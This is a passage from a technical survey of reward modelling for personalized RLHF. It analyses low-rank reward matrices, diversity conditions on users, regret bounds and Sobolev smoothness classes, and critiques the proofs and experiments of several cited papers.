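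Their proof, like the one for linear rewards, compares noise with curvature. At the true table, the gradient of the likelihood is a random matrix with mean zero, and its largest singular value is at most of order $\sqrt{m\log m/n}$. Setting $\lambda$ to at least twice this value stops the estimator from fitting noise spread over many singular directions. The error matrix then has most of its weight in about $2k$ directions, so its nuclear norm is at most of order $\sqrt{k}$ times its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The gain from fitting noise is therefore at most about $\lambda\sqrt{k}$ times the Frobenius norm, and the curvature outweighs this gain once the squared error exceeds order $k\lambda^2$.

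Three conditions must hold. Users and pairs must be sampled at random across the whole table. The rewards in each row must sum to zero, which fixes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined. The bound $\alpha$ must be moderate compared with the typical size of the rewards, so that large rewards are not confined to a few cells. Suppose one user likes one item and dislikes another, and all other rewards are zero. The table has rank 1, but only that user's comparisons involving those two items give any information about it, and a random sample would probably miss them.

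Lu and Negahban simulated rank-4 tables with equal numbers of users and items, from 100 to 250 of each, and plotted the error against $n/(km\log m)$. The curves for the four table sizes nearly coincided, as the bound predicts when the model is correct.

Candès and Plan remove the logarithm and come within a constant factor of the minimax error, but each of their measurements is a randomly weighted sum of all the matrix entries. Their result does not apply to comparisons in a table, which each involve one row and two columns. *Match Made with Matrix Completion* (2026) considers data from matchings and adds an explicit rank limit to the nuclear-norm penalty. According to its analysis, the limit is crucial for a near-optimal error rate, though it makes the problem non-convex again.

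A small average error can also hide a large error for a few users or responses, which matters if the system then picks each user's favourite. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, address this for a table of language models' scores on different tasks, where each comparison is a vote between two models on one task. They split the data into three parts:

- On one part they compute the nuclear-norm estimate and keep only its top $k$ patterns over tasks.
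- On another they hold these patterns fixed and refit each model's $k$ coordinates by logistic regression, using only comparisons that involve that model.
- On the last they hold the models' coordinates fixed and refit those of each task in the same way.

Each refit has only $k$ unknowns, so Li and colleagues can bound the largest error in the table as well as the average. They assume that every task and every pair of models appears equally often, up to a constant factor. They also assume incoherence, meaning that no single task or model accounts for much more than its share of a pattern.

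### Gradient steps on two factors

The alternative is to write $\Theta = AB^\top$ and run gradient descent on $A$ and $B$ directly. This guarantees rank at most $k$ and requires storing only $k(p+q)$ numbers, so it suits large problems better than repeated singular value decompositions of a full matrix. It is closely related to the nuclear norm, since Fan and colleagues use the identity

$$\|\Theta\|_* = \min_{AB^\top=\Theta} \tfrac12\big(\|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2\big),$$

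where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm and the factors have enough columns to represent $\Theta$. An ordinary penalty on the size of the factors is therefore a nuclear-norm penalty on their product.

Analysts often prove entrywise bounds for the convex method by showing that its solution is very close to the factored method's solution. Fan and colleagues explain that this proof fails for the Bradley-Terry likelihood. The likelihood's gradient depends on the probabilities $\sigma(AB^\top)$, and applying the logistic function to every entry of a low-rank matrix generally produces components outside the span of $A$ and $B$. They instead fit the matrix of choice probabilities with penalized least squares and convert the fitted probabilities back into scores.

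The factored problem is not convex. For example, if the algorithm starts at $A=B=0$, both gradients are zero and it never moves. The usual remedy is to start close to the truth with a spectral estimate, which is computed from singular vectors. Guo and Moothedath compute such an estimate for tasks whose numerical rewards the learner can observe. For each task, they multiply each observed reward by its feature vector and average the results. They use these averages as the columns of a matrix and take its top $k$ singular vectors as the shared features. They then fit each task's $k$ weights by least squares, with no gradient steps afterwards.

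The expected value of this matrix is $\Sigma_\phi\Theta^\top$, where $\Sigma_\phi = \mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]$. Its singular vectors therefore span the true shared features only if multiplying by $\Sigma_\phi$ maps that space to itself, as it does when all feature directions are equally common. Otherwise one has to correct for $\Sigma_\phi$ first. For comparisons, one can replace each reward with $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$, depending on which option won, and use feature differences in place of features, because $\sigma(z) - \tfrac12$ is close to $z/4$ when the reward gap $z$ is small.

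Compared with the nuclear norm, factorization needs a value for $k$, a good starting point, and data varied enough that the likelihood curves in every low-rank direction. A good starting point is often the hardest of these requirements to meet.

### Low-rank contextual RLHF

*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) uses factorization in an RLHF method called LoCo-RLHF, with the bilinear reward $a_u^\top\Theta\phi(x,y)$, where $\Theta$ has rank $k$. If the only user feature is a constant, this reduces to the linear reward model. With rank 1, it covers the case where everyone has the same reward but some people choose more consistently than others. The model also covers a population made up of a fixed number of known types, each with its own linear reward.

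The algorithm has three stages.

To find the subspaces, the method uses part of the data to maximize the likelihood over $\Theta=AB^\top$, updating $A$ and $B$ in turn. A small penalty keeps the two factors balanced in size. The singular vectors of the estimated $\Theta$ give $k$ important directions in the space of user features and $k$ in the space of response features.

**Reducing the dimension.** Lee and colleagues rotate the coordinates so that these directions come first. If the estimated directions were exact, all of $\Theta$ would lie in the upper-left $k\times k$ block. In practice, the two neighbouring blocks contain first-order errors, and the lower-right block contains only products of two errors, so the algorithm drops it. In the example with 50 and 768 features, this removes a 45 by 763 block and leaves 4,065 numbers to estimate. The algorithm estimates them by ordinary logistic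 regression on the remaining data.

**Choosing a pessimistic policy.** The algorithm applies Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method to the reduced parameters.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting policy falls short of the optimal one by at most

$$O\left(C^*\sqrt{\frac{k(p+q)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

The factor $C^*$ measures coverage, as in the linear case. Applying Zhu and colleagues' method to all $pq$ products of a user feature and a response feature would replace $\sqrt{k(p+q)/n}$ in the bound with $\sqrt{pq/n}$. In the example, the low-rank bound is about a third as large.

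Two features of the theorem limit this advantage. First, gradient descent must start near the true matrix. Lee and colleagues suggest starting from the unrestricted maximum likelihood estimate, but that estimate is accurate only when $n$ is well above $pq$, and the low-rank assumption was supposed to make that much data unnecessary. A nuclear-norm start, as in Li and colleagues' method, might avoid this problem. Second, the theorem assumes that the covariance matrix of the $pq$ feature products has no zero eigenvalue, and the first-stage error bound contains the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue. If the feature vectors have bounded length, this eigenvalue is at most of order $1/(pq)$. The error from the dropped block falls like $1/n$, faster than the main term, but with constants this large, $n$ may have to be very large before the main term dominates.

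LoCo-RLHF also applies when the people who supply the comparisons differ from those who will use the system. In Lee and colleagues' example, college students give the feedback and preschool children are the users. If the system has access to each user's features, it chooses a response for that user. If it doesn't, it has to give everyone the same response to a prompt, and the algorithm maximizes the average reward over its users. Because the reward is linear in $a_u$, the algorithm can do this by replacing $a_u$ with the average features of the users who send that prompt. A single linear reward fitted to the pooled data would instead reflect the students' preferences.

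This works only if the designer knows the features of the target population and the data contain enough variation in them. If all the annotators are students of the same age, the covariance condition fails, and the data contain no information about the effect of age.

Lee and colleagues first tested LoCo-RLHF on simulated users with 20 features and 10 possible actions, where $\Theta$ had 20 rows and 29 columns. They used between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons and repeated each run 20 times. They compared the method with a greedy and a pessimistic policy, both based on the unrestricted estimate. They made the data unbalanced by having a large share of the comparisons involve the same two actions. LoCo-RLHF had the smallest shortfall in every setting, and its lead grew as the data became less balanced. Its shortfall was almost zero at rank 1, and its advantage was smaller at ranks 3 and 5. Lee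 and colleagues plotted these results but did not state the sizes of the gaps.

The simulations are easier than their dimensions suggest. The full matrix has 580 entries, so even the smallest dataset had more comparisons than unknowns. The "rank 3" matrix is also close to rank 1, with the largest singular value accounting for about 99 percent of the sum of its squared singular values. This is because its non-zero columns, which are proportional to $(1/j,\, 1/(j+1),\, 1/(j+2))$ for $j=1,\dots,9$ and scaled to equal length, point in similar directions. To test whether a standard information criterion could recover the rank, Lee and colleagues used a different matrix with equal diagonal entries, and the criterion selected the correct rank reliably as $n$ grew. Their experiments used the whole dataset for both stages because this gave the best results, although the proof requires splitting the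 data between them.

Their other test uses PersonalLLM, a benchmark with 9,402 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts. Each prompt has responses from eight language models, and ten existing reward models score each response. Lee and colleagues used the ten scores as response features, drew user features at random, built a low-rank $\Theta$ as in the simulations, and generated choices from the Bradley-Terry model. LoCo-RLHF again had the smallest shortfall and stayed stable when they added irrelevant features, while its competitors got worse. The test shows that the method works with realistic response features, but not that people's preferences are low-rank, because Lee and colleagues built the low rank into the simulated users.

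### Low rank plus rare exceptions

A low-rank model fits poorly when a few entries of the reward matrix are exceptional, such as a large bonus for one action in one state. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) allow for such entries in *What Fundamental Structure in Reward Functions Enables Efficient Sparse-Reward Learning?* They study an agent that rarely observes its reward. Their reward matrix has $p$ states as rows and $q$ actions as columns.

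The paper begins with a lower bound for rewards without structure. Suppose only one state-action pair has a reward, the agent doesn't know which, and it observes the reward for each attempt only with a small probability $\rho$. To find the rewarding pair, it may have to try all $pq$ pairs about $1/\rho$ times each, so it needs on the order of $pq/\rho$ attempts. The stated theorem has an extra factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the difference in value that the agent must detect. The printed argument does not support this factor, because its rewards have no noise, so observing the reward once is enough. The paper also describes structure as reducing the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial, but $pq/\rho$ is already polynomial in the number of states and actions.

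Every reward matrix in this lower bound has one non-zero entry and therefore has rank 1, so low rank alone does not make the problem easier. The incoherence assumption excludes these matrices, as does the limit on $\alpha$ in Lu and Negahban's theorem.

Shihab and colleagues then model the reward as $R = L + S + E$, where $L$ has rank at most $k$, $S$ has few non-zero entries and $E$ is noise. Their estimator minimizes a weighted sum of the nuclear norm of $L$ and the absolute values of the entries of $S$, subject to fitting the observed rewards. An agent visits some pairs far more often than others, so the estimator weights each observation by $1/\rho_{ij}$, where $\rho_{ij}$ is the probability of observing the reward for state $i$ and action $j$. Their recovery theorem assumes that $L$ is incoherent and that these probabilities are not too small. It bounds the error in $L$ by

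$$C\left(\tau\sqrt{\frac{k(p+q)}{m_{\text{eff}}}} + \frac{\|S\|_1}{\sqrt{m_{\text{eff}}}}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the noise level, $\|S\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $S$ over the observed pairs, and $m_{\text{eff}}$ is the sum of $1/\rho_{ij}$ over the same pairs.

The first term has the form of a parameter count divided by a sample size, but $m_{\text{eff}}$ is a doubtful measure of sample size. A pair enters the sum with probability $\rho_{ij}$ and contributes $1/\rho_{ij}$ when it does, so the expected sum is $pq$ no matter how little the agent has observed. The paper refers to its appendix for the full proof, but the appendix contains only implementation details. The theorem is therefore weaker support for low-rank rewards than Lu and Negahban's theorem, which is proved.

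In the experiments, the agent uses an estimated reward only when its confidence interval is narrow and otherwise receives a bonus for exploring. On 26 Atari games, the agent averaged 1.42 times the human score, compared with 1.25 for a strong baseline, but the 95 percent intervals overlapped. The low-rank model brought no benefit on a simulated humanoid control task, which Shihab and colleagues describe as having a high-rank reward.

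Shihab and colleagues mention smoothness as another structure worth studying but do not define or analyse Sobolev classes. The closest they come is an optional penalty that keeps rewards similar in neighbouring states. Their theory assumes that the agent observes numerical rewards rather than human preferences. In their one experiment with synthetic, noisy comparisons, their method predicted 89 percent of preferences correctly, compared with 82 percent for PrefPPO, an existing method for learning from preferences.

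## What low-rank learning requires of the users

A low-rank reward model needs few comparisons from a new user because it reuses features learned from earlier users. This works only if the earlier users differed in enough ways to reveal the features that the new user cares about.

### Shared features first, then a new user's weights

Suppose each of $U$ users supplies $n_u$ comparisons, so that $n = Un_u$. In the first stage, the learner fits the shared features $f_1,\dots,f_k$ and all the users' weights together, by maximum likelihood or another low-rank estimator. In the second stage, a new user supplies some comparisons, and the learner keeps the features fixed and fits only this user's $k$ weights, by logistic regression on the feature differences $f(x,y)-f(x,y')$.

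The second stage needs little data. By the large-sample formula for linear rewards, reaching a typical error of 0.5 in the reward gap takes at least about 80 comparisons with $k=5$ features. Fitting a separate weight for each of the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B would take about 65,000. But the learner no longer changes the shared features at this stage, so the new user's comparisons cannot correct errors in them.

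### Users who are too much alike

Suppose responses have two features, detail and warmth, and every training user weighs them equally. Some users have weights $(1,1)$ and others $(2,2)$, so they differ only in how consistently they choose. Response A has features $(1,0)$ and response B has $(0,1)$. Each training user assigns A and B the same reward, so each response wins half the time, no matter how many users or comparisons the dataset contains.

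The choices depend only on the sum of detail and warmth, and the learner finds that one feature. The data do not determine a second feature, because giving it zero weight for every user fits equally well. Suppose a new user has weights $(1,-1)$, so they like detail and dislike warmth. This user picks A over B 88 percent of the time. The learned feature has the same value for A and B, so the learned model predicts 50 percent whatever weight the user is given on that feature.

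The average of $w_u w_u^\top$ over users, a $k\times k$ matrix, measures this problem. Here it has one positive eigenvalue and one zero eigenvalue, which corresponds to the direction $(1,-1)$. If half the users instead had weights $(1,\,1.1)$ and half had $(1,\,0.9)$, the eigenvalues would be about 2 and 0.005. The data would then identify both directions in principle, but learning the weaker one as accurately as the stronger would take roughly 400 times as many comparisons.

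The model still predicts the training users' choices correctly, because none of them cares about the direction it failed to learn. A test on held-out comparisons from the same users would therefore not detect the problem.

### An early guarantee

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) analyse both stages in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Their learner fits a function that maps a pretrained $d$-dimensional feature vector to $k$ shared features, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. It then chooses a pessimistic policy for each user, as in Zhu and colleagues' method.

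The diversity condition requires the $k\times U$ matrix whose columns are the users' weight vectors to have a smallest squared singular value of at least a constant times $U/k$. If no weight vector is longer than $W$, the $k$ squared singular values sum to at most $UW^2$, so the smallest is at most $UW^2/k$. The condition therefore requires the users' weights to be spread evenly over all $k$ directions, up to a constant factor.

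With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy for user $u$ falls short of the best policy by at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{k\,\log\big(N(1/n,\mathcal{R})/\delta\big)}{n} + \frac{k+\log(U/\delta)}{n_u}}.$$

The factor $C$ includes coverage and the usual exponential dependence on the largest reward gap, and the formula leaves out a small regularization term. The first fraction comes from learning the shared features from everyone's data, and the second comes from learning one user's weights from that user's data. For a new user with the same number of comparisons, the bound is almost identical, with $\log(1/\delta)$ in place of $\log(U/\delta)$.

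The proof uses the users' diversity between its two stages. The likelihood controls errors in the users' rewards, which are products of features and weights. If the weights cover all $k$ directions, no large error in the features can cancel out for every user, so small errors in the rewards imply small errors in the features. This step introduces the factor of $k$ in the first fraction. The features are identified only up to a rotation, which doesn't matter because the new user's weights can rotate with them.

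When the shared features are linear in the pretrained ones, the log covering number is of order $k(d+U)$, up to logarithmic factors. The first fraction is then about $k^2(d/U+1)/n_u$, compared with $d/n_u$ for fitting each user separately. With $d=4{,}096$, $k=5$ and 1,000 users, sharing features makes the fraction about 32 times smaller. With fewer than about $k^2=25$ users, the bound gives no advantage over separate fitting. Park and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below order $\sqrt{k/n_u}$, so each user's own weights must still be learned even when features are shared. For linear features, their upper bound exceeds this limit by a factor of about $\sqrt{k}$ even when $U$ is very large.

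Two further assumptions deserve caution. The first is that if two feature maps predict nearly the same rewards on average for a diverse set of users, then some rotation brings them close on every response. This excludes feature maps that differ only on rare responses. Park and colleagues prove this first assumption for linear features under a condition on the data. The second is that sample covariances are accurate for all candidate features at once, which takes on the order of $d$ pairs in the linear case. It is unclear from the theorem whether each user's own data must reach this threshold. If so, a new user would need thousands of comparisons before the guarantee applied, and much of the practical benefit would disappear.

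### Uneven weights and leftover preferences

Real users are unlikely to fit exactly $k$ evenly weighted directions. Let $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ be the singular values of the matrix of all users' weights on the original $d$ features. The condition number $\sigma_1/\sigma_k$ measures how unevenly these weights cover the $k$ directions that the model keeps. The leftover energy, $\sum_{j>k}\sigma_j^2$, measures the part of the weights outside those directions. Dividing it by the number of users $U$ gives the approximation error, which is the smallest average squared error in the users' weights that any rank-$k$ matrix can achieve.

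Suppose 1,000 users have squared singular values of 500, 300, 150, 40 and 10. The table gives the consequences of three choices of $k$.

| $k$ | Condition number | Average squared error left over |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 0 |

A larger $k$ reduces approximation error but adds directions in which few users differ, and these are the hardest to estimate. The remaining error is averaged over users, so a single user with an unusual taste adds little to it, even if the rank-$k$ model fails to capture that taste entirely.

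The same quantities matter when the learner adapts a network's internal weights. In a shared form of LoRA, user $u$'s weight matrix is $M_0 + BA_u$, where $M_0$ is the pretrained matrix, $B$ is shared by all users, and $A_u$ is specific to user $u$. Placing the updates $BA_u$ side by side gives a matrix of rank at most $k$, the number of columns of $B$. The users' updates must vary enough to identify $B$, and the model cannot represent any part of the update a user needs that lies outside the column space of $B$.

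### More comparisons or more raters

A dataset also has to represent people who did not contribute to it. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, bound how far a model's average loss on the training data can be from its average loss over the whole population. They draw $U$ raters at random, and each rater judges $n_u$ random pairs. They cap the logarithmic loss and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. For one fixed model, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference is at most

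$$\frac{1}{3U}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18gU\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n_u}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\,\right],\qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the loss across one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters. $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the expected loss across raters. The formula is Bernstein's inequality applied to the raters' average losses. A rater's average loss over $n_u$ comparisons has variance $V_{\text{between}}+V_{\text{within}}/n_u$, and averaging over $U$ independent raters divides this variance by $U$. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters gives a more accurate estimate of their losses but no information about whether they resemble everyone else.

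For example, let $V_{\text{within}}=0.04$, $V_{\text{between}}=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$. With 100 raters and 10 comparisons each, the bound is 0.047. Unlimited comparisons from the same 100 raters lower it only to 0.042. Spreading the original 1,000 comparisons over 1,000 raters lowers it to 0.020.

Learning shared features requires at least two comparisons from the same rater, even though the bound for a fixed total number of comparisons is smallest with one per rater. If raters are drawn at random and each judges one pair, the data depend only on the average choice probability for each pair, which is what an ordinary pooled model fits. Such data cannot be used to tell whether the people who prefer detail in one comparison also prefer it in another. Barreto and colleagues extend the bound to two-stage learning by treating the second stage as part of the model, and this also requires several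 comparisons per rater.

When the learner chooses from a class, $g$ also includes the logarithm of the class's covering number, and the bound has an extra term for the radius of the covering balls. A class that distinguishes between users is larger, which loosens the bound without lowering the loss if all users agree. When users disagree, such a class can achieve a lower loss than any pooled model.

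### Learning features for simulated raters

Barreto and colleagues tested these ideas on prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, which has 60,829 training pairs and 985 test pairs. They defined 13 features, such as length and the number of adverbs, and gave each simulated rater a weight of $+1$ or $-1$ on each feature. The rater always chose the response with the higher weighted sum. The learner had no access to these features and had to learn its own by training Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model, with its last layer replaced by $k$ outputs.

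The model, with 32 learned features and only ten comparisons from each of 500 new simulated users, predicted about 70 percent of their choices correctly. Accuracy rose with the number of training raters. The model adapted well with 30 comparisons per user and improved only slightly with more.

One comparison in the experiment isolates the effect of knowing who made each choice. Barreto and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the pooled choices, then refitted its last layer to each new user. The refitted model did no better than the unadapted one. Apparently, pooled training had not produced features for what raters disagreed about, so refitting the weights could not help. More flexible networks with user-specific inputs did poorly with ten comparisons. Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, performed at chance when given the same ten examples in the prompt.

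Barreto and colleagues also varied the probability $\pi_+$ that a user likes any given feature. The average of $w_uw_u^\top$ has smallest eigenvalue $4\pi_+(1-\pi_+)$, so users are most diverse at $\pi_+=0.5$ and identical at $\pi_+=1$. Accuracy increased as users became more alike, but the difference was small with 32 or more features. This does not contradict the two-feature example, because the new users came from the same distribution as the training raters. The experiment did not include new users whose tastes were rare or absent among the raters.

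In a second test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as users, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on the PersonalLLM benchmark. They kept only pairs on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority. They held out each reward model in turn and adapted the low-rank model to it with 50 comparisons. The low-rank model matched or beat the pooled baselines in most cases. These users were not built from 13 known features, but each reflects the averaged choices of many people, so adapting to one is still not the same as adapting to an individual.

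### Diversity and bounded regret

A deployed system can keep collecting comparisons as it serves users. Its regret is the total reward lost over all rounds by not recommending each user's best response. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, claims that a form of user diversity is both necessary and sufficient for this total to stay bounded as the number of rounds grows. Kang had earlier proved bounded regret for a single reward function. The new proof of sufficiency is correct, but the claim of necessity fails because it conflicts with Kang's own offline theorem.

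In the two-response version of the model, a random user from a fixed, finite set sends a prompt in each round. The system draws two responses from its current policy, observes which one the user chooses, and refits all features and weights by maximum likelihood. It does not deliberately explore. The policy includes the usual penalty for deviating from the reference policy, but regret is calculated from the reward of the top-scored response, not the rewards of the sampled ones.

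Kang's diversity condition compares the true reward with alternatives in the class. Consider alternatives whose user weights lie within $\rho$ of the true ones, but whose recommendations would cost at least a fixed amount of reward. Let $g(x,y)$ be the difference between their features and the true features, after subtracting the average over the reference policy's responses to each prompt. Diversity holds if

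$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w_u^\top g(x,y))^2\big]$$

stays above some positive number for all these alternatives as $\rho$ goes to zero, whichever reward in the class is the true one. In words, a change in the features that leads to worse recommendations must also change the rewards that users report on. The users need not cover directions that never affect a recommendation. Kang shows that diversity holds whenever the average of $w_uw_u^\top$ has no zero eigenvalue, which is a weaker requirement than the even spread in Park and colleagues' condition.

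**The reward gap.** Kang makes two assumptions throughout. The reward class must be compact and continuous, which roughly means bounded parameters and no sudden jumps. Under every reward in the class, each user must also have a unique best response to almost every prompt, ahead of all others by at least $\Delta_{\min}$. Two rewards that differ by less than $\Delta_{\min}/2$ everywhere then have the same best responses. A compact class can contain only finitely many rewards that are all at least this far apart, so it has only finitely many distinct sets of best responses. Any fitted reward therefore has either zero expected regret or at least some fixed positive amount.

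Kang defends the gap assumption as a way of ignoring differences too small for people to perceive, but it is a severe restriction. A class that contains every weight vector up to some length violates it, because zero weights make all responses tie. More generally, any continuous path between two rewards with different recommendations passes through a tie. A class that satisfies the assumption must therefore consist of separate pieces, with the same recommendations throughout each piece.

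**Why regret stays bounded.** Diversity implies that any reward with positive regret has an expected loss at least $\gamma_0$ above that of the true reward, when the responses come from the reference policy. The penalty keeps the probability of each response within a factor $e^{2\eta B}$ of its reference probability, where $B$ is the largest reward in absolute value. The system therefore never stops testing the alternatives, and the loss difference on its own data is at least $\gamma=e^{-4\eta B}\gamma_0$. A concentration argument then gives a probability of at most $2Ne^{-ct}$ that the reward fitted after $t$ rounds has any regret, with

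$$c=\frac{\gamma^2}{128(\log 2+2B)^2}$$

and $N$ the covering number of the class at radius $\gamma/32$. These probabilities have a finite sum over all $t$, so the total expected regret is finite.

With $B=1$, $\eta=1$ and $\gamma_0=0.1$, $1/c$ is about 280 million, and the bound on total regret exceeds a billion.

For a fixed dataset drawn from the reference policy, the same argument bounds the expected regret by $\varepsilon$ once $n$ exceeds a constant times $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Chen and Tan's result for linear rewards has the same exponential form and also relies on a unique best response to each prompt.

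Kang simulated ten users with ten shared features and gave each user 100 prompts with 100 possible responses. The best response always had a reward at least 1.0 higher than any other. Kang ran the simulation once for each of three values of $\eta$, for 400,000 rounds each time.

| $\eta$ | Regret after 200,000 rounds | Regret after 400,000 rounds | Last round with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37,805 | 37,805 | 102,781 |
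| 1 | 40,630 | 40,902 | 379,720 |
| 2 | 41,351 | 41,362 | 225,496 |

Regret almost stopped growing, consistent with the theorem, although one run still made a mistake near the end. The second response in each pair came from a uniform distribution instead of the current policy, so the runs explored more than the algorithm in the theorem does. With fixed datasets of up to 100,000 comparisons and 10, 50 or 100 users, average regret fell roughly exponentially. Kang ran no simulation in which diversity failed, so the results do not show how much diversity contributed.

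Kang also proves a lower bound. If diversity fails, regret over $T$ rounds must grow at least like $\log T$ for any learner that keeps its response probabilities within a fixed factor of the reference policy's. The proof uses two possible true rewards that are nearly identical but have different best responses in a fixed share of cases. Until the learner has enough data to tell them apart, any response it recommends in those cases is wrong under at least one of the two. Kang chooses a pair close enough to remain indistinguishable for about $\log T$ rounds, and each of those rounds adds a fixed amount of regret.

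The proof uses pairs of reward functions that can be arbitrarily close. For any $T$, a close enough pair would remain indistinguishable for all $T$ rounds, and regret would grow in proportion to $T$. Kang's assumptions rule out such a sequence of ever-closer pairs. In a compact class, the pairs would have a limit in which the two rewards are equal but have different best responses, which is impossible when the best response is unique.

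Kang's offline theorem supports the same point. Its proof derives the loss difference $\gamma_0$ from compactness and the reward gap alone. The online theorem proves that this loss difference is equivalent to diversity. Every class that satisfies those two assumptions is therefore diverse in Kang's sense, and the logarithmic lower bound applies to no class.

This fits the two-feature example. If all the training users weigh detail and warmth equally, a wrong model that still gets the sum of the two right gives them all the correct recommendations. A model that gets the sum wrong by enough to change a recommendation also predicts their choices wrongly, so the error shows up in the data. Kang's regret counts only the users who supply the data, and it can be bounded even when their weights do not cover every direction. The theorem does not cover the new user with weights $(1,-1)$, whose recommendations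 still depend on the missing direction.

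## Sobolev reward classes: definition, size and rate

A Sobolev class can describe a single user's reward if a map $\phi$ sends each prompt-response pair $(x,y)$ to a point $z=\phi(x,y)$ in a $d$-dimensional space where similar responses lie close together. The map could be a language model's embedding, rescaled to fit the unit cube. The reward is then an unknown function $r(z)$.

### Measuring smoothness

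Suppose there is only one feature, such as a response's length, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The squared Sobolev norm of order 1 is

$$\|r\|_1^2 = \int_0^1 \big(r(z)^2 + r'(z)^2\big)\,dz .$$

The norm of order $s$ adds the average squares of the higher derivatives, up to the $s$-th. A Sobolev class of order $s$ is the set of rewards whose norm is at most some number $W$.

Similar responses then have similar rewards. The difference between two rewards is the integral of the slope between them, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

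$$|r(z)-r(z')| \le W\sqrt{|z-z'|}.$$

With $W=1$, two responses whose lengths differ by 1 percent of the range differ in reward by at most 0.1.

Sharp local changes in a reward add a lot to its Sobolev norm. At order 1, a reward that rises by 1 over a stretch of width $h$ has slope $1/h$ there, which adds $1/h$ to the squared norm. A rise over a tenth of the range therefore adds 10, and a rise over a hundredth adds 100. At order 2, the same rise with its corners rounded off adds about $1/h^3$, which is 1,000 for the first width and 1,000,000 for the second. A reward with a jump, such as a bonus for staying under a word limit, belongs to neither class.

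Fourier coefficients give an equivalent definition. Write a periodic reward as a sum of waves, $r(z)=\sum_j c_j e^{2\pi i jz}$. Each derivative multiplies $c_j$ by $2\pi i j$, so up to constant factors the squared norm is

$$\|r\|_s^2 = \sum_j (1+4\pi^2 j^2)^s\,|c_j|^2 .$$

In the Fourier form of the Sobolev norm with order $s = 2$, a wave that repeats ten times across the range adds about 9,500 times as much to the squared norm as a wave of the same height that repeats once. This form also allows $s$ to be a fraction.

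In $d$ dimensions, the norm includes all partial derivatives up to order $s$ (*Causal Modeling with Stationary Diffusions*, 2023, appendix). In the Fourier version, $j$ becomes a vector of $d$ whole numbers, one frequency per coordinate, and its squared length $|j|^2$ replaces $j^2$. *Minimax Regret for Sobolev Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) uses the corresponding integral for functions that need not be periodic.

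A reward's smoothness depends on both the person's preferences and the embedding. For example, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, so a reward for correctness is smooth only if the embedding puts the two answers far apart.

### Smooth on average or smooth everywhere

Some theorists assume Hölder smoothness instead, which limits how fast a function can change at every point. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) defines the norm of order $\beta$ as the sum of the largest absolute values of all derivatives of order below $\beta$, plus a term that limits how fast the highest-order ones can change. At order 1, this means that no slope may exceed a fixed number. The paper uses the assumption to recover rewards from an agent's behaviour.

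The function $|z-\tfrac12|^{3/4}$ shows how the two definitions differ. Its slope grows without limit near $z=\tfrac12$, so it is not Hölder smooth of order 1. But its average squared slope over the unit interval is finite, about 1.6, so it belongs to a Sobolev class of order 1. A Sobolev class can therefore include the reward function of a person who reacts strongly to a small set of responses, as long as the function is smooth enough elsewhere.

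Sobolev and Hölder classes of the same order have the same metric entropy, up to constants, and the same minimax rate for average squared error. The difference between them matters for worst-case error, because a function of Sobolev order $s$ in general has Hölder smoothness of only $s-d/2$.

*Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2019) uses Hölder smoothness to connect linear rewards, where the learner can extrapolate from any observation, with non-differentiable rewards, where only nearby observations help. The smoother the reward, the more distant the observations the learner can use.

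### Why the order must exceed $d/2$

Consider a spike of height 1 and width $h$ in $d$ dimensions. Its derivatives of order $s$ have size about $h^{-s}$ on a region of volume about $h^d$, so its squared norm is about

$$h^{d-2s}.$$

If $s > d/2$, narrow spikes of fixed height have large Sobolev norms. If $s < d/2$, their norms fall to zero as they become narrower. Even with a bound on the norm, a learner could then fit all the comparisons by putting a narrow spike at every response that a person chose, while leaving the reward almost unchanged everywhere else. The same is possible at $s = d/2$ with a more careful choice of spike shape.

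The Fourier form gives the positive half of the result. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$|r(z)| \le \sum_j |c_j| \le \|r\|_s\Big(\sum_j (1+4\pi^2|j|^2)^{-s}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

About $m^{d-1}$ frequency vectors have length close to $m$, so the last sum behaves like $\sum_m m^{d-1-2s}$, which is finite exactly when $s>d/2$. In that case, the norm bounds the reward at every point, and every function in the class is continuous.

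A space of functions with this property is a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). It has a kernel $k(z,z')$, which measures the similarity between points, such that $r(z)$ is the inner product of $r$ with $k(z,\cdot)$. The Matérn kernels, which have a parameter $\nu>0$, are the standard choice for Sobolev spaces. With lengthscale 1, $\nu=\tfrac12$ gives $k(z,z')=e^{-|z-z'|}$, and larger $\nu$ gives smoother kernels.

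The RKHS norm divides the squared size of each Fourier component of $r$ by the Fourier transform of the kernel. For a Matérn kernel this transform is proportional to $(2\nu+4\pi^2|\omega|^2)^{-(\nu+d/2)}$ at frequency $\omega$. Dividing by it gives the Sobolev weight of order

$$s=\nu+\frac d2,$$

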